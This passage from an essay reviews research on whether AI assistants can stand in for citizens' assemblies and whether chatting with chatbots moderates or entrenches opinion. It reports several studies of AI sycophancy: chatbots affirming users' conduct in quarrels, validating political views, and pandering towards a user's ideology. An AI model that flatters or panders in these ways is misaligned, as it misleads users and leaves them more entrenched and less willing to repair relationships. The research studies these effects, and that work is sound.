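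Flechtner then tried to create disagreement by giving the models personas. A program sorted the assembly members' survey answers into five clusters per topic, a language model turned each cluster into a description of an outlook, and each of five models adopted one. In 60 discussions, starting diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index didn't improve. The personas came to agree somewhat more about the considerations, but their rankings of the options barely changed. In the human groups, agreement had grown more on the options.

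This pilot was a hard test for the models. They were instructed to "adopt this viewpoint consistently" in both the discussion and the surveys, which gave them little encouragement to reconsider. The clustering also overrepresented unusual people. On one topic, energy policy, three of the five personas represented only five of the 29 people. Personas might do better if they could change their minds and their proportions were closer to those of a real assembly.

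### What this means for an assistant's user

Flechtner's results matter most if an assistant claims to stand in for an assembly. If the citizen asked, "What would ordinary people conclude if they talked this through?", an assistant could run a discussion among five personas and report the outcome in seconds. She would have little reason to believe it, because the models start out too alike, and personas that made them differ didn't make them reason as people do. Lafont's objection would apply even if the simulation were accurate, because the citizen would still be deferring to a discussion she took no part in.

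The results apply less to a citizen who argues with one assistant, because she brings a view and life experience that none of the models had. Even if five copies of a model all think alike, one of them may still be able to explain to her why her neighbour supports legalization. That argument might change her mind, however the model produced it.

Flechtner accepts that models can be tools for human reasoning, for example by summarizing information or raising considerations a person has missed. But in Flechtner's view, people who try to convince a model already treat it as a fellow reasoner, a status current models haven't earned. This view seems too strict. A lawyer can rehearse a case before a colleague who plays the judge and still know that the court may rule differently. Similarly, a citizen can use an assistant to find the weak points in her case, as long as she doesn't take its agreement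 as a sign that her neighbour would agree.

Researchers could test assistants more directly by giving the survey to people. One group would discuss assisted dying individually with assistants, a second would discuss it with one another, and a third would do both. Because the index compares pairs of people, researchers can calculate it even for people who have never met. If the first group improved as much as the second, that would support Goodin's confidence in private reflection.

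The first group could also score high because everyone used the same assistant and picked up its way of connecting considerations to policies. The index would then rise even though nobody had dealt with anyone else's reasons. To test this, researchers could give people different assistants, or ask each person to explain a stranger's ranking and let the stranger judge the explanation.

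## Whether talking to assistants exposes people to opposing arguments

Several teams have tested how chatbots affect people, usually by having people chat with one for a few minutes and then measuring their opinions or choices. In one experiment, a flattering chatbot moved people away from the side they had started on, while in another, an affirming chatbot left people surer that they were right. The results look contradictory partly because exposure to other views can mean at least four things.

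Suppose the citizen who opposes assisted dying chats with an assistant. She *meets* an opposing argument if the assistant presents one, such as her neighbour's religious case for legalization. She *understands* it if she could put it in a way he would accept. She *changes her mind* if she moves towards legalization, and she *respects her opponents* more if she comes to think better of people like him. These don't always happen together. She might understand her neighbour's argument and still oppose legalization, or change her mind without understanding it because the assistant sounded confident. Most experiments measure changes of mind because a survey can do that easily.

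### Ten minutes with a chatbot, a weekend with strangers

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether chatbots shift opinion in the same direction as deliberative polls do. It used 65 proposals from four American polls on taxes, benefits, energy, voting rules and chatbots (the last from the US part of Meta's forum). An online sample of 4,088 Americans rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, chatted with one of six models, such as GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, and then rated the proposals again. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the topic, for ten minutes on average, and the rest chatted about travel as a control group.

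Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chats. The link was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01), where p is the chance of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed. It didn't appear in the control group, so it seems to come from discussing the topic, not just from using a chatbot or answering the questions twice.

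The spread of opinion, measured by standard deviation (roughly the typical distance between a person's rating and the average), fell by 0.13 points in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the chats. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed after the chats.

A poll and a chat can change the average opinion by the same amount but have opposite effects on how spread out opinions are. In an invented example, four people rate a proposal 2, 4, 6 and 8. A poll might change their ratings to 4, 5, 6 and 7, and a chat might change them to 2, 4, 7 and 9. Both raise the average from 5 to 5.5, but the poll cuts the standard deviation from 2.2 to 1.1 and the chat raises it to 2.7. The real changes were much smaller. Hewitt and colleagues found the link with the polls even when they looked separately at people with different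 starting opinions.

The evidence that chats drive people apart is weak. The rise was only 0.1 on a ten-point scale and didn't differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07). A safer conclusion is that the chats didn't bring people together the way the polls did. Hewitt's team suggests that chatbots may be more sycophantic than political opponents, but the experiment didn't test this.

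A deliberative poll is an appealing yardstick for a chatbot because people can agree that the procedure is fair without agreeing on where opinion should go. But a chatbot can match a poll's result without matching its reasoning. Suppose a poll in the invented country moved people towards strict limits because they had learned how two doctors check for pressure. A chatbot that frightened users with stories of greedy heirs might move them just as far in the same direction and score just as well. Hewitt and colleagues concede that chatbots may work through quite different mechanisms, and they don't propose training models to match the polls. A chatbot could also score worse for improving on a poll, for instance by supplying a fact that the experts who wrote the briefing had left out. Polls also go out of date, and Hewitt and colleagues omitted immigration because the relevant information had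 changed since the last poll.

The comparison of spreads also puts the chatbots at a disadvantage, because participants in Meta's forum had a weekend, balanced materials and each other to talk to, while the chats were short and solitary. To judge the chatbot itself, researchers would have to give both groups the same time and materials. But the comparison fairly measures what citizens lose by having a quick chat instead of a meeting, and most of them will have only the quick chat. Farrell and Han would question using a deliberative forum as the standard, since they think research on AI and democracy relies too much on deliberation and random selection.

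### Flattery with counterarguments in it

Ordinary chatbots present opposing arguments even when they flatter users. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,510 Americans to make ten decisions each from a set of 30, most of them unrelated to politics. The decisions included dividing money between a savings account and a fund, estimating a tax bill, and choosing how much of $3 to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either immediately or after chatting for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In some chats, the researchers had told the model to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

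Of the considerations that the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning, but the chat still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chat, their choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average, and the chat cut this gap by 0.22, about a fifth. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the participant's leaning, and the gap stayed about the same as without a chat. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected chatting to widen the gap.

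The earlier arithmetic of one-sided arguments helps explain the result. The citizen knows four arguments against legalization and two for it, so 67% of her arguments are on her side. Suppose an assistant gives her five more against and three more for. Its answer is 63% on her side, about as lopsided as the ordinary chatbot's. But she now knows nine arguments against and five for, so her side's share falls to 64%. An assistant that leans her way can still moderate her if it leans less than she does. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the opposing arguments may also count for more because she is less likely to have thought of them.

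Some evidence suggests that people learned from the chats. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The moderation was weaker where the chatbot gave more supporting arguments, so extra thinking time doesn't seem to explain it.

How far this carries over to assisted dying is unclear. The task closest to ordinary politics was about a hypothetical policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. The chats moderated people about as much on moral tasks as on others, which is encouraging, but few people's identities are tied to a redistribution game. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may do more harm where identity or pride is at stake.

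### Hearing that one was right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. Some got a chatbot that disapproved of what they had done. The others got a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", according to the 2025 version of the paper.

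On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those whose chatbot disapproved. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts and a single written reply, the differences in feeling right were 2.04 and 1.53 points. Participants trusted the affirming chatbots more and were more inclined to use them again.

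Affirming replies mentioned or considered the other person's perspective less often, so users who received them were less likely to encounter an opposing argument. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received affirmation apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Users had little chance of noticing the slant. A Stanford news article (2026) reports that participants rated both kinds of chatbot as equally objective. The models seldom told users outright that they were right. For example, when someone had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, one model replied that this seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

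Commercial models are often this agreeable without special instructions. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 of them on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged each writer to be in the wrong. The models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average.

The experiments included neither a neutral chatbot nor a group without a chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. They therefore can't show whether affirmation made people more certain or disapproval made them less certain.

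In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied political attitudes with 3,285 people and four topics. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, the chatbots validated users, disagreed with them or had no special instructions. Validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeing ones did the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann, discussing the study, report that standard models had no effect on political attitudes.

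The change in attitudes came from one-sided facts, while validation made the chats more enjoyable. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, too, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. If this holds generally, a developer can keep an assistant's tone friendly as long as the assistant presents the other side's facts.

An assistant that only disagrees with people also risks seeming biased to them. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people saw the disagreeing chatbots as highly biased and the validating ones as unbiased. Balanced answers may avoid this problem, since people in the study by Stray and colleagues approved of them only a little less than of answers that argued their own side.

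Validation may also make people less inclined to turn to one another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,364 people spent three weeks either using no chatbot or discussing personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. The sycophantic group's preference for asking friends and family over AI was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. Feeling understood by the chatbot accounted for more than half of the difference. The effect is small and concerns stated preferences about personal matters, but it counts against sycophantic assistants on the test of return.

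### Who makes the opposing argument

Teachers often have students debate against their own opinions, and classroom studies have found that this reduces polarization. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tried the exercise with a chatbot on 527 American Democrats and Republicans. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.1, opened with a provocative claim about an issue such as postal voting, and the participant had to argue the opposite. Some participants defended their own view against the chatbot's arguments. Others had to attack their own view while the chatbot defended it. A group of 58 instead wrote essays on one side or the other.

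People who argued their own side moved further towards the opposing position than the devil's advocates did, and warmed more towards the people who held it. Both differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

On a questionnaire about taking the other side's perspective, people who defended their own view against the chatbot scored 0.74 standard deviations higher than those who defended it in an essay. Among devil's advocates, who argued against their own view, those who faced the chatbot scored 0.53 standard deviations lower than those who wrote an essay. The chatbot gave these devil's advocates only arguments for the opinion they already held, and Zhu and colleagues think that hearing it defended so articulately discouraged them from reconsidering it.

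By the second session, two weeks later, the warmer feelings had worn off among people who had argued their own side, though that session used a new issue, so they were rating a different group of opponents. The devil's advocates reported that they had become slightly better at taking other people's perspectives in general. Having to invent the arguments may have had a delayed benefit, but the team hadn't planned this analysis, a third of the participants had dropped out, and the comparison with essay writers was based on ten people.

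Changing one's mind and respecting opponents were largely separate. Among people who argued their own side, the shift in their positions could account for only 15% of the extra warmth towards opponents. Despite that warmth, support for democratic norms fell relative to the essay writers, though 44% of participants had started with the highest possible score and couldn't go higher.

These results favour steering an assistant to argue against the citizen using it. They don't show that an assistant would do this better than her neighbour, because nobody in the experiment debated another person. Also, 17% of the participants assigned to play devil's advocate never argued against the chatbot, which probably made that exercise seem less effective than it is.

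### Why the results seem to clash

The experiments disagree less than their titles suggest, because they made different comparisons.

| Experiment | What people got | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and colleagues | An open discussion of policy proposals | A chat about travel, and earlier polls |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Mildly sycophantic advice, mostly on non-political choices | No advice, or more sycophantic advice |
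| Cheng and colleagues | Approval of their conduct in a quarrel | Disapproval |
| Rathje and colleagues | Validation of their political views | Disagreement, or an ordinary chatbot |
| Zhu and colleagues | A chatbot that argued against their view | A chatbot that argued for it, or a solitary essay |

A chatbot that devotes 38% of the considerations it raises to the other side can leave people with more moderate views than if they had received no advice. One that almost never mentions the other side can leave them more entrenched than one that pushes back. The same product might do both, depending on the question. Someone estimating a tax bill benefits from being corrected, while someone describing a quarrel would like to hear that she behaved well.

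Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer approval to disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. These findings are compatible, since people may like some agreement without wanting more and more of it.

The teams also used different measures of polarization. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions, and Hewitt's team measured the spread of everyone's opinions. Suppose two opponents of a policy both rate it 3 and two supporters both rate it 7. If chatting leaves the opponents at 1 and 6 and the supporters at 4 and 9, the gap between the average opponent and the average supporter falls from 4 to 3, but the standard deviation of all four ratings rises from 2.0 to 2.9.

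On political questions, the evidence about ordinary chatbots comes mainly from Hewitt's and Rathje's teams. Neither found that a short chat clearly entrenched people in their views or brought them closer together. How much of the other side's case the chatbot presents seems to matter most, and instructions can change that a great deal.

### Does everyone end up in the same middle?

Some commentators expect assistants to draw people towards the same moderate, expert-approved opinions. The philosopher Dan Williams called this effect "technocratising" in March 2026 (Language Log, *AI ↔ Social Media?*, 2026). *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes his claim that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion", whereas social media had shifted it away. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, offers a commercial explanation: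 developers build mainly for businesses such as law firms and banks, which need accurate answers, while social media feeds reward whatever holds people's attention.

Researchers who study polarization replied in the Miami Herald that social media companies hadn't meant to polarize anyone either, but had wanted to keep people on their sites, and polarization was a by-product. The researchers see a similar pattern emerging in the AI industry.

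The best-known evidence for moderation is a simulation published in the Financial Times in March 2026, in which language models played the users. Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* reported that every major chatbot steered hardliners on both sides towards the centre. Grok pulled users towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left. The chatbots almost never endorsed conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines. According to the news site Hvylya, the simulated users discussed 61 topics from a large American election survey, and half of the users had political personas drawn from real Americans' beliefs.

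James Rosen-Birch objected in UnHerd (2026) that the method assumed much of its result. By this account, Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's opinion after a chat as

new opinion = 0.8 × user's opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

If two users start at −10 and +10 on a scale from left to right and the chatbot answers 0 to both, the formula moves each of them a fifth of the way toward that answer, to −8 and +8. If the chatbot instead panders, answering −6 to the left-wing user and +6 to the right-wing one, they end at −9.2 and +9.2. The formula therefore shows them converging even though each has heard only their own side. It can show them moving apart only if the chatbot's two answers are further apart than the users' initial opinions.

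The simulation does show that the chatbots were less extreme than hardliners, and Burn-Murdoch says this held even when the chatbots had information about the user's politics. But the 20% figure is an assumption about how people react, and Rosen-Birch adds that the study cited for it tested models instructed to persuade. Simulated users may also be poor stand-ins for people, just as groups of models were for citizens' assemblies.

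*AI Pandering* (2026) reports nearly the opposite result from an audit that also used simulated users. ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60–90% of conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Depending on the user's politics, they also recommended different news sources and expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had likewise found that a user's stated ideology shifts a model's answers. Both findings can be true, because a chatbot can move some way towards a hardliner's view and still be closer to the centre than the hardliner is.

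Evidence from real users only partly supports the prediction that people will converge on a common middle. Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable differences in how their six models changed people's opinions, although people rated the chats quite differently. Rival assistants may therefore shift their users' opinions in much the same way. But a shared shift doesn't by itself bring people closer together, because if everyone moves one point to the left, the average changes but the spread stays the same.

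Moving people towards a common middle isn't always desirable either. An honest assistant should draw people towards the expert view on whether vaccines cause autism, but experts have no special authority on how much risk to accept in assisted dying. If an assistant nudged everyone in the invented country towards strict limits, polarization would fall, but only a tenth of citizens favoured strict limits beforehand, and the nudge might work without giving anyone a better argument for them. It could also weaken support for a minority's position, such as that of the disabled citizens who think doctors underrate their lives, before the majority had considered it.

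### Comparisons that nobody has made

None of these experiments compared the three pluralistic designs with one another on users. Researchers have mostly compared assistants that take the user's side with assistants that oppose it, in effect testing two ways of steering. They have also varied the manner of disagreement. Zhu and colleagues found that a collaborative tone helped the devil's advocates but made little difference to people who argued their own side. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, tested several communication styles with 1,035 people, always using a chatbot that opposed one of the participant's most polarized political views.

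There is less evidence on assistants that present a range of views. Stray and colleagues compared balanced answers with one-sided ones, but people only rated the text and couldn't ask questions about it. The ordinary chatbots in the other studies often mentioned both sides, though they weren't instructed to cover every reasonable view. None of these experiments included assistants that match their users' opinions.

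Researchers also need a better way to measure understanding. The questionnaire Zhu's team used asks people how well they took the other side's perspective, and people can be wrong about that.

A direct test might have opponents and supporters of assisted dying put the same question to assistants of each of the three designs. Researchers could count the opposing arguments in the transcripts, have people on the other side grade how well each participant describes the opposing case, and ask participants a month later whom they had talked to about assisted dying. Participants in the opinion-matching group would need several separate chats, because each answer gives only one view.
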